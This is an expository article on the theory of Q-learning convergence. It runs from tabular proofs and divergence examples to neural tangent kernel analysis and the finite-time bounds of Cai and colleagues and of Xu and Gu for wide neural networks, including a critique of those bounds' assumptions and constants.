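# Finite-time convergence of Q-learning with over-parameterised neural networks, and why infinite-width results do not cover practical networks

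## Q-learning from tables to neural networks, and what a finite-time bound says

Q-learning is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Christopher Watkins introduced it in 1989. The original version keeps a table with one number for every combination of situation and action, and researchers proved in the early 1990s that these numbers converge to the correct values. A video game has far too many possible screens for a table, so practitioners use a neural network instead. The network version has no such general guarantee, and its estimates can grow without bound. Several theorems prove that it converges at a known rate when the network is wide enough, but whether they cover the networks people actually train is a harder question.

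### States, actions and the Bellman operator

The setting is a Markov decision process. At each step an agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a), which depends only on s and a. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, their discounted sum is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ) in absolute value, which is 100 for γ = 0.99.

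A Q-function gives the expected discounted sum of future rewards after taking action a in state s. Q* is the Q-function of the best policy. An agent that knows Q* can act optimally by picking, in each state, the action with the highest value. Q* satisfies a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max Q*(s′,a′)

The sum is over next states s′, and the maximum is over next actions a′. The right-hand side can be computed for any table Q, even an incorrect one. It therefore defines the Bellman optimality operator, written B here, which turns one table of values into another. Q* is the table that B leaves unchanged.

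B also moves every other table closer to Q*. Let D be the largest gap between two arbitrary tables Q₁ and Q₂ over all state-action pairs, which is their distance in the maximum norm. If we apply B to both and subtract the results, the rewards cancel, leaving γ times an average, over next states, of max Q₁(s′,·) − max Q₂(s′,·). Since no entry differs by more than D, the maxima differ by at most D, and so does their average difference. The new gap is therefore at most γD, which makes B a contraction. Setting Q₂ = Q* shows that each application of B multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so repeated application, known as value iteration, converges to Q* from any starting table. Convergence can be slow when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99 and a starting error of 100, the bound guarantees an error below 1 only after 459 rounds.

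### Why the table converges

Value iteration requires the transition probabilities, which a learning agent does not have. Tabular Q-learning replaces them with experience. After each observed step from s to s′ it changes one entry:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here α is a step size between 0 and 1, and the bracketed term is the temporal-difference error, the difference between a target and the current prediction. The target includes the table's current estimate of the value at s′, which is called bootstrapping. That estimate uses the action with the highest estimated value at s′, regardless of which action the agent takes next. Q-learning can therefore use off-policy data, which is collected by a policy other than the greedy one being evaluated.

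Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the Q-table converges to Q* with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes for each state-action pair sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. They treated each past experience as a card in a deck. Drawing from the deck simulates an artificial decision process whose optimal values are exactly those in the current Q-table, and this process approaches the real one as the deck grows. Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, reworked this argument so that it needs only one outside theorem.

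Newer proofs, which carry over better to neural networks, split each update into its average and a random remainder. The remainder averages out because the squared step sizes have a finite sum, and the average part can move the estimates as far as needed because the step sizes have an infinite sum. It remains to show that the average part shrinks the error. If a share d of all visits goes to the pair (s,a), a full average step keeps a fraction 1−d of that entry's old error and adds d times an error that B has already shrunk by a factor of γ. The step therefore multiplies the worst error by at most 1 − d(1−γ), where d is the share of the rarest pair. If γ = 0.99 and the rarest pair gets 1% of the visits, that factor is 0.9999. If some pair gets no visits, the factor is 1 and the proof no longer guarantees convergence. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) verifies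 a proof of this type in the proof checker Lean 4, for a fixed data-collecting policy that can reach every state-action pair and step sizes of 1/(t+2)^ν with ν between 2/3 and 1.

### From table entries to weights

Watkins and Dayan already warned that Q-learning may not converge correctly when something other than a table stores the values. Let Q_θ be a function with adjustable weights θ, such as a neural network. The usual update is

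θ ← θ + α [r + γ max Q_θ(s′,a′) − Q_θ(s,a)] ∇Q_θ(s,a)

where ∇Q_θ(s,a) is the gradient, the list of rates at which the prediction changes with each weight. For a table that gradient is 1 for the entry in question and 0 elsewhere, and the formula turns back into the tabular update.

The Q-learning update is called a semi-gradient because it uses only part of the gradient of the squared temporal-difference error. The target depends on θ, as the prediction does, so true gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, would also include the target's rate of change. The update leaves that part out and moves the prediction towards the target as if the target were fixed.

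*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) states that temporal-difference updates are not the gradient of any objective. An example with two table entries, θ₁ and θ₂, shows why. Suppose state 1 leads to state 2 and state 2 leads back to itself, with zero rewards, one action each and equally frequent updates. The average change in θ₁ is proportional to γθ₂ − θ₁, and the average change in θ₂ is proportional to γθ₂ − θ₂. If these were the partial derivatives of one smooth function, its mixed second derivatives would be equal, so the derivative of the first expression with respect to θ₂ would equal the derivative of the second with respect to θ₁. The former is γ and the latter is 0, so no such function exists when γ > 0.

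That example uses a table, and tabular Q-learning converges, so the missing loss function does not cause divergence by itself. It does remove the usual reason for expecting convergence, which is that each small step decreases a function that is bounded below. Convergence then depends on whether the update is still a contraction.

### Two states and one weight

The standard example of failure, from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), uses a single weight. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) uses it to explain the problem. State s₁ has the feature 1 and state s₂ has the feature 2, so a weight w gives them the values w and 2w. The process moves from s₁ to s₂ and stays there (in the full version, it ends with a small probability at each step). All rewards are zero, so the correct values are also zero, and w = 0 represents them exactly. Each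 state has only one action, so the maximum is taken over a single value, and this is Q-learning in its simplest form.

Now train only on the transition out of s₁. The target is γ·2w, the prediction is w and the gradient is 1, so each update adds α(2γ−1)w to the weight. For γ above 1/2 that pushes w away from zero, whatever its sign. With γ = 0.99, α = 0.1 and a starting weight of 10, every update multiplies w by 1.098:

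| Updates so far | Value of s₁ | Target for s₁ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 19.8 | 9.8 |
| 1 | 10.98 | 21.74 | 10.76 |
| 2 | 12.06 | 23.87 | 11.81 |
| 10 | 25.5 | 50.4 | 25.0 |
| 50 | 1,072 | 2,122 | 1,050 |

Each correction to s₁ raises s₂ by twice as much, so the target grows faster than the prediction. A smaller step size only slows the divergence. In a table with the same starting values, 10 and 20, the entry for s₁ would climb to 19.8 and stop, because updating s₁ doesn't change the entry for s₂. That answer is wrong, since s₂ itself is never updated, but it is finite.

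Including s₂ in the training data helps only a little. At w = 10 its target is 19.8 and its prediction is 20, so the error is −0.2. Multiplying by the gradient of 2 gives a pull of −0.4, compared with +9.8 from s₁. In general, if a share p of the updates goes to s₁, the average direction is [p(2γ−1) − 4(1−p)(1−γ)]w, or (1.02p − 0.04)w for γ = 0.99. The weight still diverges with equal shares. It shrinks only when s₁ gets less than about 4% of the updates, which on-policy data would easily satisfy because the process spends nearly all its time in s₂. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a two-state example with data weights of 0.99 and 0.01, where the update direction is about +0.97 times the weight, which matches the formula.

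*TD Convergence* (2023) identifies the similarity of the two states' representations as the root cause of the divergence. Because the states share one feature, no update can change the value of one state alone. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that a slightly richer function avoids the problem. If the value is w(φ+u), where φ is the state's feature and u is a second learnable number, the estimates rise sharply and then return to zero, even with equal updating. More weights do not always prevent divergence, however. A larger example that Leemon Baird published in 1995, with seven states and eight weights, diverges even though its features can represent every possible set of values exactly.

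All these failures combine a function that generalises across states, bootstrapped targets and off-policy data, which together are called the deadly triad. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that deep Q-learning has all three. Its data are off-policy because it trains on a store of old experience that may not match the current policy.

Even with linear functions, Q-learning does not always diverge. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L2*, proved that the weights of unmodified linear Q-learning approach a bounded set at a known rate if the agent gathers its data with a suitable softmax policy, which favours high-valued actions smoothly and keeps some random exploration. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds rates that hold with probability 1 and bounds that hold with high probability. These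 results are consistent with the two-state example because the mix of training data there is fixed by hand, while the theorem of Liu and colleagues uses data from a policy that changes along with the weights. Bounded weights do not guarantee accurate values, and Liu and colleagues prove convergence to Q* only for the tabular case.

### How to read a finite-time bound

The 1992 theorem concerns the limit of infinitely many steps. A finite-time bound puts a ceiling on the error after a definite number of steps T. For a network of width m, meaning m units in each hidden layer, the ceiling typically has the form

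error ≤ approximation error + C₁/√T + C₂/m^c

with positive constants C₁, C₂ and c. The approximation error is the distance from Q* to the nearest function in the family that the proof considers, and no amount of training reduces it. The term in T is the price of limited data and limited steps. The term in m is the price of treating a finite network as if it were a simpler, idealised one.

In an invented example, the bound is 0.5 + 100/√T + 10/m^(1/4), where T is the number of training steps and m is the number of units per layer. With a million steps and 10,000 units per layer, it equals 0.5 + 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.6. Training for a hundred times as many steps lowers it only to 1.51. Widening the network to 100 million units per layer, with the original million steps, lowers it to 0.7, but no amount of training or width can lower it below 0.5.

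The constants in a bound matter as much as the exponents. They may include powers of 1/(1−γ), of the network's depth or of the distance the weights are allowed to move. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, predicting zero everywhere is never wrong by more than 100, so an error bound of 5,000 is useless even if correct. Bounds also differ in which error they control. The contraction argument controls the error at the worst state-action pair, whereas bounds for networks often control an average over the training data, which can be small even when errors on rarely visited pairs are large. A large bound does not prove that a network will perform badly, because it is only an upper limit on the error.

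A rate such as 1/√T or 1/T is called sub-linear because it is slower than linear convergence. In optimisation, "linear convergence" means geometric convergence, where the error shrinks by a constant factor per step, as in value iteration.

| Steps T | 1/√T | 1/T | 0.99^T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 0.00004 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ |

Under a 1/√T rate, getting one more correct decimal digit takes a hundred times as many steps, whereas under the geometric rate in the last column it takes about 230 extra steps, regardless of how many have already been taken. If the bound is on the squared error and falls like 1/√T, the error itself falls only like T^(−1/4), and the next digit takes ten thousand times as many steps.

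### The linearised network and the neural tangent kernel

The idealised network behind the term in m is a linear one. Let x stand for a state-action pair written as a vector, and θ₀ for the random starting weights. The linearised network is the first-order Taylor expansion around them:

Q_lin(x; θ) = Q(x; θ₀) + ∇Q(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

It can still be a complicated function of x. It is linear only in the weights, with the starting gradients as its fixed features.

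In such a model, an update at one input moves the output at another by a simple amount. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, expanded the Q-learning update in this way. To first order, an update at x with temporal-difference error δ changes the value at x̄ by αK(x̄,x)δ, where

K(x̄,x) = ∇Q(x̄) · ∇Q(x)

is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. For a table, K is 1 when the two pairs coincide and 0 otherwise.

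Suppose a network with four hidden units computes Q(x) = ½ Σ b_r max(0, w_r·x), where the factor ½ is 1/√m for m = 4. The output signs b_r are fixed at +1, −1, +1, −1, and the trainable weight vectors w_r are (1,1), (1,−1), (−1,1) and (−1,−1). A unit is active, and contributes to the gradient, only when its input w_r·x is positive, so K(x̄,x) equals x̄·x times the fraction of units that are active at both inputs. Units 1 and 2 are active at x = (1,0), and units 1 and 3 are active at x̄ = (0.6,0.8). Since x·x = 1 and x̄·x = 0.6, K(x,x) = 1 × 2/4 = 0.5 and K(x̄,x) = 0.6 × 1/4 = 0.15. An update at x with δ = 2 and α = 0.1 therefore raises the value at x by 0.1 and the value at x̄, which the agent has not visited, by 0.03.

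These predictions are also exact for the real network, because no unit switches on or off. With a step twenty times larger (αδ = 4), the value at x rises by 2 in the linearised network but by only 1.5 in the real one, because the second weight vector moves from (1,−1) to (−1,−1) and its unit switches off at x.

Such accidents are rarer in wider networks. Each active weight vector moves by an amount proportional to αδ/√m, so with a hundred times as many units, each one moves a tenth as far, while together they change the output by about as much as before. A smaller fraction of the units flip, and the kernel hardly changes. With independent Gaussian starting weights, K(x̄,x) in this example settles near 0.21 as the width grows, compared with 0.5 for K(x,x). In the limit of infinite width, the kernel stays constant throughout training, as St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026) state for Q-networks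 in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*.

Q-learning with a constant kernel is easier to analyse but can still be unstable. Q-learning on a linearised network is linear Q-learning, and so is the two-state example, whose kernel has diagonal entries 1 and 4 and off-diagonal entries 2. Achiam and colleagues derived a condition under which the average update is a contraction in the maximum norm. The step size must be small enough and, in each row of the kernel, the off-diagonal entries must add up to less than (1−γ)/(1+γ) times the diagonal entry, with each entry weighted by how often its state-action pair appears in the data. For γ = 0.99, that ratio is 1/199. The four-unit network has an off-diagonal entry of 0.15 and a diagonal entry of 0.5, so its ratio is about 60 times too large if both inputs are equally frequent. Achiam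 and colleagues call the condition extremely restrictive, but it is sufficient rather than necessary, so a network that violates it may still converge. A convergence proof for such a network needs another source of stability. The obvious candidate is the data distribution, which determined whether the single weight in the two-state example converged.

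## A two-layer network trained on independent samples

The data distribution does stabilise learning in a simpler problem than Q-learning, estimating the values of one fixed policy from that policy's own experience. *Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves that a wide two-layer network solves this problem at a known rate, then extends the proof to Q-learning with a further condition on the data. The shorter conference paper, *Neural Temporal-Difference Learning Converges to Global Optima*, covers only the fixed policy, but the journal article, *Neural Temporal Difference and Q Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima* (2024), includes the Q-learning theorem.

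### The linear proof behind the neural one

Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates Q^π, the Q-function of a fixed policy π. Its update is the same as the Q-learning update, except that the target uses the action a′ that π takes at s′ instead of the maximum over actions. If the agent follows π for long enough, the share of time it spends at each state-action pair converges to a stationary distribution μ. The whole proof depends on the fact that if a pair x = (s,a) is drawn from μ, the next pair x′ = (s′,a′) also has distribution μ.

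Bhandari, Russo and Singal (2018), in *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation*, gave the argument for a linear function with fixed features φ(x) of length at most 1. Let θ* be the weights at which the average update is zero, and let e(x) be the difference between the current prediction and the prediction under θ*. The average update is then E[(γe(x′) − e(x))φ(x)]. To see whether it points towards θ*, take its inner product with θ* − θ. Since φ(x)·(θ* − θ) = −e(x), the result is

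E[e(x)²] − γE[e(x)e(x′)] ≥ (1−γ)E[e(x)²]

The inequality follows from Cauchy–Schwarz, which bounds E[e(x)e(x′)] by the square root of E[e(x)²]·E[e(x′)²]. Because x and x′ have the same distribution, that square root equals E[e(x)²]. The average update therefore always has a component towards θ*, which is larger when the predictions are further off. Cai and colleagues call this one-point monotonicity, since it concerns the direction towards a single point. This property substitutes for the missing loss function, because each small average step reduces the distance to θ*.

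The average update also has length at most 2√E[e²], so a step of size α reduces the squared distance to θ* by at least [2α(1−γ) − 4α²]E[e²]. With α = (1−γ)/4, the bracket equals (1−γ)²/4. The reductions cannot total more than the initial squared distance, D², so with exact average updates the mean of E[e²] over T steps is at most 4D²/((1−γ)²T), which is a 1/T rate.

### The network and its projection ball

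Cai and colleagues use the network

Q(x;W) = (1/√m) Σ b_r max(0, w_r·x)

where the sum runs over m hidden units and W stands for all the weight vectors w_r together. Units of this kind are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. The input x is a vector of length 1 in d dimensions, with d > 2. The output signs b_r are random, +1 or −1, and stay fixed. Each w_r starts from an independent Gaussian with variance 1/d per coordinate, which gives it a length of about 1, and training changes only these vectors.

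At each step, the algorithm draws an independent transition from the stationary distribution and makes a TD update. If the new weights W are more than a distance B from the starting weights W(0), the algorithm moves them to the nearest point within that distance. The set of weights within distance B of W(0) is called the projection ball. (From here on, B is this radius and no longer the Bellman operator.) The algorithm also keeps a running average of the weights, and its final output is the network with the averaged weights. It uses the average because the proof bounds the mean error over all steps and does not bound the error at the last step.

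The squared movements of all the units add up to at most B², so a typical unit moves by no more than about B/√m, a tiny fraction of its length when m is large. The network's output can still change by a useful amount. The squared length of its gradient is the share of units that are active, which is at most 1, so the output at any input can move by up to B from its starting value. If the true values reach 100 and the network starts near zero, B must therefore be about 100 or more.

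### Why few units switch

As in the four-unit example, the real network differs from the linearised one only through units that have switched on or off at x since the start of training. The proof must show that these units have little effect.

Suppose the weight vector w_r of unit r has moved a distance ρ_r from its initial value w_r(0). Since x has length 1, w_r·x has changed by at most ρ_r. If the unit has switched at x, then w_r·x has changed sign, so it has changed by at least |w_r(0)·x|. The unit can therefore have switched only if |w_r(0)·x| ≤ ρ_r, so x must lie in a thin band around the plane where the unit originally turned on.

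The proof assumes that the data do not concentrate in such bands. For every unit vector w, the probability that |w·x| ≤ τ must be at most c₀τ, for some constant c₀. The probability that unit r has switched on a random input is then at most c₀ρ_r/‖w_r(0)‖. This assumption rules out finite state spaces. If a single input had positive probability, then for any w perpendicular to it, the band with τ = 0 would have positive probability, but the bound requires zero.

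Averaging over the units and applying Cauchy–Schwarz with Σρ_r² ≤ B² gives

expected share of switched units ≤ c₁B/√m

where c₁ is c₀ times the square root of the average of 1/‖w_r(0)‖². For Gaussian starting weights that average is d/(d−2), which explains why the theorem needs more than two input dimensions.

Each switched unit contributes at most 2ρ_r/√m to the gap between the two networks. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz again bounds the squared gap by 4B² times the fraction of switched units, so the average squared gap is at most 4c₁B³/√m.

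For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in three dimensions, c₀ = 1 and c₁ = √3. With B = 1 and 10,000 units, at most 1.7% of the units (about 170) have switched at a typical input, and the root-mean-square gap is at most 0.26. With a million units, the limits fall to 0.17% (about 1,700 units) and 0.08. The bound allows more units to switch in the wider network, but each has moved less and contributes less to the output.

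The change in the gradient must also be bounded, because the update is the temporal-difference error times the gradient. The squared change in the gradient since the start equals the share of switched units, and the squared temporal-difference error is of order B². The average update of the real network therefore differs from that of the linearised network by a vector of length ε, where ε is of order B^(3/2)m^(−1/4).

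### From the linear rate to the neural rate

What remains is the linear proof with an error term. Let W* be the limit point of the linearised network inside the projection ball, and let e(x) be the difference between the linearised network's predictions at the current weights and at W*. For exact average updates, Cai and colleagues derive a descent inequality of the form

‖W(t+1) − W*‖² ≤ ‖W(t) − W*‖² − [2α(1−γ) − 8α²]E[e²] + 2α²ε² + 4αBε

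(The paper gives the last term as 2αBε, but two points in a ball of radius B can be 2B apart. This does not change the rate.) The projection does not weaken the bound, because projecting two points onto a convex set never increases the distance between them. The first two terms on the right are those of Bhandari and colleagues with a slightly larger constant. The last two arise because the algorithm follows the real network's updates, while the proof is about the linearised network.

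Setting α = (1−γ)/8 and adding up the steps as before gives the result for exact average updates. The mean squared difference between the trained network and the limit point, averaged over inputs from μ and over random starting weights, is at most

16B²/((1−γ)²T) + O(B³m^(−1/2) + B^(5/2)m^(−1/4))

A real agent sees one transition at a time, so its updates are noisy. The variance σ² of the noise is of order B². At every step, the noise adds at most α²σ² to the expected squared distance, while the systematic progress is proportional to α. Over T steps, the average error is roughly (B² + Tα²σ²)/(Tα(1−γ)). A step size of 1/√T makes both parts shrink in proportion to 1/√T, and no other power of T does better. The first term of the theorem becomes 16(B² + σ²)/((1−γ)²√T), and the width terms do not change.

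The factor 16/(1−γ)² is 160,000 for γ = 0.99, but it is needed only for short runs. The proof by Cai and colleagues shows that a factor of 2/(1−γ), or 200, is enough once T exceeds (8/(1−γ))², or 640,000 steps. Dividing the descent inequality by its bracket shows that the B^(5/2)m^(−1/4) width term also has a factor of order 1/(1−γ), which the O-notation hides and longer training does not remove.

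With exact updates, linear TD learning also converges geometrically. Bhandari and colleagues show that the squared distance to θ* shrinks at least as fast as exp(−(1−γ)²ωT/4), where ω is the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix and measures how well the data determine the weights in the worst direction. This guarantee is weak for a wide network. The linearised network has md weights, and the md eigenvalues sum to at most 1 because the gradient's length is at most 1. So ω is at most 1/(md), and the guaranteed rate slows as the network widens. The sub-linear bound does not depend on ω.

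Cai and colleagues also treat fixed-policy evaluation with H hidden layers. This analysis no longer needs the thin-band assumption, and its bound holds with high probability over the starting weights. However, the width term becomes B^(8/3)m^(−1/6)H⁸, up to logarithmic factors. With five hidden layers, H⁸ is 390,625, and the error falls more slowly with width than in the two-layer case.

### The theorem for Q-learning

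For Q-learning, the algorithm instead draws data from the stationary distribution of an exploration policy that tries every action with positive probability, and computes the target using the action with the highest value under the current network.

The pair (s′,a′) with the greedy action a′ no longer has the same distribution as (s,a), so the step that gave the factor 1−γ fails. Cai and colleagues instead assume an exploration condition. For any two functions that the linearised network can express inside the projection ball, the root-mean-square difference on the visited pairs must be at least γ+ν times the root-mean-square difference between their maxima over actions, for some ν > 0. One-point monotonicity then holds with the factor ν/(γ+ν) in place of 1−γ, and the rest of the proof is almost unchanged. The thin-band assumption must now cover every action available in a state, since the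 maximum may select any of them.

Their Theorem 6.3 states that, with a step size of order 1/√T, the mean squared difference between the trained network and the limit point is

O(B²T^(−1/2) + B³m^(−1/2) + B^(5/2)m^(−1/4))

The term B²T^(−1/2) is the usual error from learning from T noisy samples. It contains B² because the squared distance from the starting weights to W* can be as large as B², and the noise variance is also of order B². It is the only term that more training reduces.

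The term B³m^(−1/2) is the squared gap between the outputs of the real and the linearised network. The proof first establishes convergence for the linearised network, and this term enters when that result is extended to the network the algorithm outputs.

The B^(5/2)m^(−1/4) term comes from errors in the updates. Each update is off by about B^(3/2)m^(−1/4), and this error is multiplied by a distance that can be of order B. The errors need not average out, because the real network's updates may deviate in the same direction at every step. Once m exceeds B², this term is larger than B³m^(−1/2), so it determines the required width. To keep it constant as B grows, the width must grow in proportion to B¹⁰.

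All three terms bound a squared error, so the last term's contribution to the error itself falls only like m^(−1/8), and halving it takes 256 times as many hidden units. The constants in the theorem also depend on ν and on the number of actions. The factor (γ+ν)/ν, which is large when ν is small, has the same role as 1/(1−γ) for a fixed policy.

### The limit point

The titles of these papers speak of global optima, which is easy to misread. What the algorithm approaches is the solution of the projected Bellman equation

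Q = Π[r + γE max Q(s′,a′)]

where Π replaces a function by the nearest one, in mean square over the data, that the linearised network can express inside the projection ball. In words, if we apply the Bellman operator to this Q and then return to the nearest expressible function, we get the same Q back. The mean-squared projected Bellman error measures how far a function is from satisfying this equation. It is zero at the solution, and that is the sense in which the solution is a global optimum. Its distance from Q* may be large.

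For a fixed policy, Cai and colleagues show that the root-mean-square distance from the solution to Q^π is at most 1/(1−γ) times the distance from Q^π to the nearest function in the set. For γ = 0.99, that factor is 100. If the set is a full linear space, not restricted to a ball, Bhandari and colleagues prove a bound with the smaller factor 1/√(1−γ²), which is about 7 for the same γ.

For Q-learning, the limit point equals Q* exactly when Q* is in the set. In that case, the Bellman operator and Π both leave Q* unchanged, so Q* solves the equation, and the exploration condition makes the solution unique. Otherwise the limit point can't equal Q*, because the limit point is always in the set. Cai and colleagues write that their theorem also implies convergence to Q*, as in the fixed-policy case, but omit the derivation for lack of space. The fixed-policy argument does not apply directly when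 Q* is outside the set, because the exploration condition compares only functions inside it. The proof would need a separate bound on the approximation error at the greedy actions.

In the limit of infinite width, each function in the set is the sum of the network's random starting function and a function h, where h can be any function with norm at most B in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space of the neural tangent kernel. This space contains weighted sums of kernel functions K(·,x_i) and their limits. The norm of h is the length of the shortest weight change that produces h in the linearised network, so a ball of radius B around the starting weights becomes a ball of radius B in the function space.

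At infinite width, a share (π−ψ)/(2π) of the units is active at both of two inputs ψ radians apart. K is cos ψ times that share, or 0.5 for identical inputs. The kernel determines the smallest B that can change the values at two inputs by prescribed amounts. For example, K = 0.482 for two inputs 0.1 radians (just under 6 degrees) apart. Raising both values by 1 requires B to be at least √(2/(0.5 + 0.482)) = 1.43. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 requires at least √(2/(0.5 − 0.482)), which is 10.4 when K is not rounded. The required B grows in proportion to the size of the changes, so raising one value by 100 and lowering the other by 100 would require about 1,040. A function that jumps at a boundary is in no ball, however large, because the required B grows without limit as two inputs on opposite sides of it approach each other.

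Cai and colleagues describe the set as rich, which is fair for smooth functions. However, the network has no bias terms and max(0,z) − max(0,−z) = z, so Q(x) − Q(−x) is a linear function of x, whatever the width or B. If both x and −x occur in the data, the network can't represent a Q* for which this difference isn't linear. Appending a constant coordinate to every input before scaling it to length 1 avoids the problem, because x and −x then can't both occur.

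### Off-policy data, no projection and correlated samples

The two-state example, trained only on the transition out of s₁, shows where the proof fails when the data do not follow a stationary distribution. There e(x) = w and e(x′) = 2w, so E[e(x)² − γe(x)e(x′)] is (1−2γ)w², which is negative for γ above 1/2. Cauchy–Schwarz still holds, but E[e(x′)²] is four times E[e(x)²], and the proof requires them to be equal. Making the network wider does not fix this, since the linearised network can fail in the same way. The theorem also does not cover a store of experience from many past policies, because it is not a sample from any single stationary distribution.

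In this example, the projection keeps the weight finite, but the weight still converges to the wrong value. Suppose w starts at 10 and B = 20, so w must stay between −10 and 30. With the same discount factor and step size as before, the weight reaches 30 after 12 updates and stays there. The correct weight, 0, is inside the ball, but the projected Bellman equation now has three solutions, at −10, 0 and 30, because the projected operator is no longer a contraction.

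Without the projection, the proof fails at an earlier point. The constant B enters the bound on switched units, the noise variance and the distance over which update errors act, and none of these has a limit known in advance if the weights can move arbitrarily far. The descent inequality alone can't show that the weights stay near their starting values without a projection, because its error terms are small only if the weights have already stayed close. Linear TD learning does not have this difficulty because its features never change. Researchers have proved finite-time bounds for it without a projection, even on correlated data, as *A Simple Finite-Time Analysis of TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2024) recounts.

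The proof uses independent sampling to replace a noisy update with its average. If the new transition is independent of the current weights, the expected update is the average update over the stationary distribution. In a single continuous run, the current weights and the next transition both depend on recent states, so the updates are biased as well as noisy. Bhandari and colleagues cite a 1996 example by Györfi and Walk in which the averaged result of a linear algorithm with correlated noise converges to the wrong limit for any constant step size.

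A small step size limits this bias if the distribution of the process approaches the stationary one geometrically from any starting state. After a number of steps proportional to log T, the current state is then almost independent of where the process was before. Over those steps the weights move by at most about log T/√T times the size of an update, so the weights from before this interval, which are nearly independent of the current state, can stand in for the current ones. This argument requires a bound on the size of an update, which the projection provides. Cai and colleagues use it to extend their multi-layer result for a fixed policy to a single run of correlated data, with an extra factor of log T and higher powers of the depth in the bound. They state that the same technique applies to Q-learning but do not write out the proof.

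## A deep network trained on one continuous trajectory

Cai and colleagues write out their Q-learning proof for a two-layer network and independent samples. An agent playing a game usually has a deeper network, and each state it sees follows from the last. In *A Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Learning with Neural Network Function Approximation*, Xu and Gu (2020) prove a bound for a network of any depth that learns from a single run. Their theorem still assumes a form of the exploration condition, which restricts it more than depth or correlated data do.

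### The algorithm and its bound

The network is

Q(x;θ) = √m W_L σ(W_{L−1} … σ(W₁x) …)

where x is a state-action pair written as a vector of d numbers, σ sets negative entries to zero, and W₁ to W_L are the weight matrices. Every hidden layer has m units. The starting weights are independent Gaussians with variance 1/m. Training changes all the matrices, including the output layer, which Cai and colleagues keep fixed.

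A policy π that stays fixed throughout training produces one continuous run of states, actions and rewards. At each step the algorithm makes the usual semi-gradient update on the newest transition. If a matrix W_l is then further than ω from its starting value, the algorithm moves it back to the nearest point within that distance. The algorithm uses no replay buffer or target network.

The projection ball has radius ω = C₀m^(−1/2)L^(−9/4), where C₀ is a constant, so it shrinks as the network widens. The norm of the network's gradient is of order √m, which cancels this shrinkage, so the outputs can move by at most a constant times L^(−7/4) at any width.

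Theorem 5.6 bounds the mean squared error against Q*, measured on data from π and averaged over T steps. With high probability over the starting weights, it is at most

3E[(ΠQ* − Q*)²]/(1−γ)² + 1/√T + C₁τ* log(T/δ) log T/(β²√T) + C₂√(log(T/δ) log m)/(βm^(1/6))

With Π as before, the first term is the approximation error. The two terms in 1/√T shrink with training, and the last term comes from linearisation. The bound fails with a probability of about 3δ. The mixing time τ* measures how long the run takes to forget its past. The number β is 1 − α^(−1/2), where α > 1 is the constant in the exploration condition. (From here on, α is this constant and η is the step size.)

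According to the abstract, the algorithm finds the optimal policy. The theorem is weaker, because even when the average error in the values is small, the wrong action can still have the highest estimated value in states that π seldom visits.

The theorem requires a width m of order dL², up to logarithms, but a lemma in its proof requires a larger width. The lemma holds only if the radius ω lies between constant multiples of d^(3/2)L^(−1)m^(−3/4) and L^(−6)(log m)^(−3). For the chosen ω, the lower limit requires m ≥ Cd⁶L⁵, and the upper limit requires m to be at least of order L^(15/2), again up to logarithms.

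### Splitting one step into three parts

The proof follows the squared distance between the current weights θ and θ*, the weights of the limit point. Let g be the step direction that the real network computes from the newest transition, with the sign chosen so that the algorithm subtracts ηg. Let g_lin be the direction that the linearised network would compute from the same transition, and let ḡ_lin be its average over the stationary distribution. Then

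g = (g − g_lin) + (g_lin − ḡ_lin) + ḡ_lin

and Xu and Gu bound the inner product of each part with θ − θ*.

The part g − g_lin is the linearisation error. Inside the ball, the gradient changes by at most a fraction of order ω^(1/3)L³ of its length, up to logarithms. Multiplying by the gradient's length, √m, and by the distance to θ*, of order ω, gives √m·ω^(4/3)L³. With the chosen radius, ω^(4/3) is proportional to m^(−2/3)L^(−3), so the powers of L cancel and m^(−1/6) remains. This explains the exponent 9/4 in the radius. (The ball limits each matrix separately, so the full distance can be √L times larger, and a factor of √L should strictly remain.)

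The cube root comes from how many hidden units a weight change can switch. In a hidden layer whose inputs have a total length of about 1, each unit's input is about 1/√m in size, and a share of about τ of the units lies within τ/√m of the switching point. Pushing these mτ units across it takes a total squared change of about mτ·τ²/m = τ³. A change of length ω can therefore switch a share of about ω^(2/3), and the gradient changes by the square root of that share, or about ω^(1/3). Xu and Gu's bound has to hold at every input. Cai and colleagues get m^(−1/4) because they average over inputs, and a weight change that switches many units at one input cannot do so at most others.

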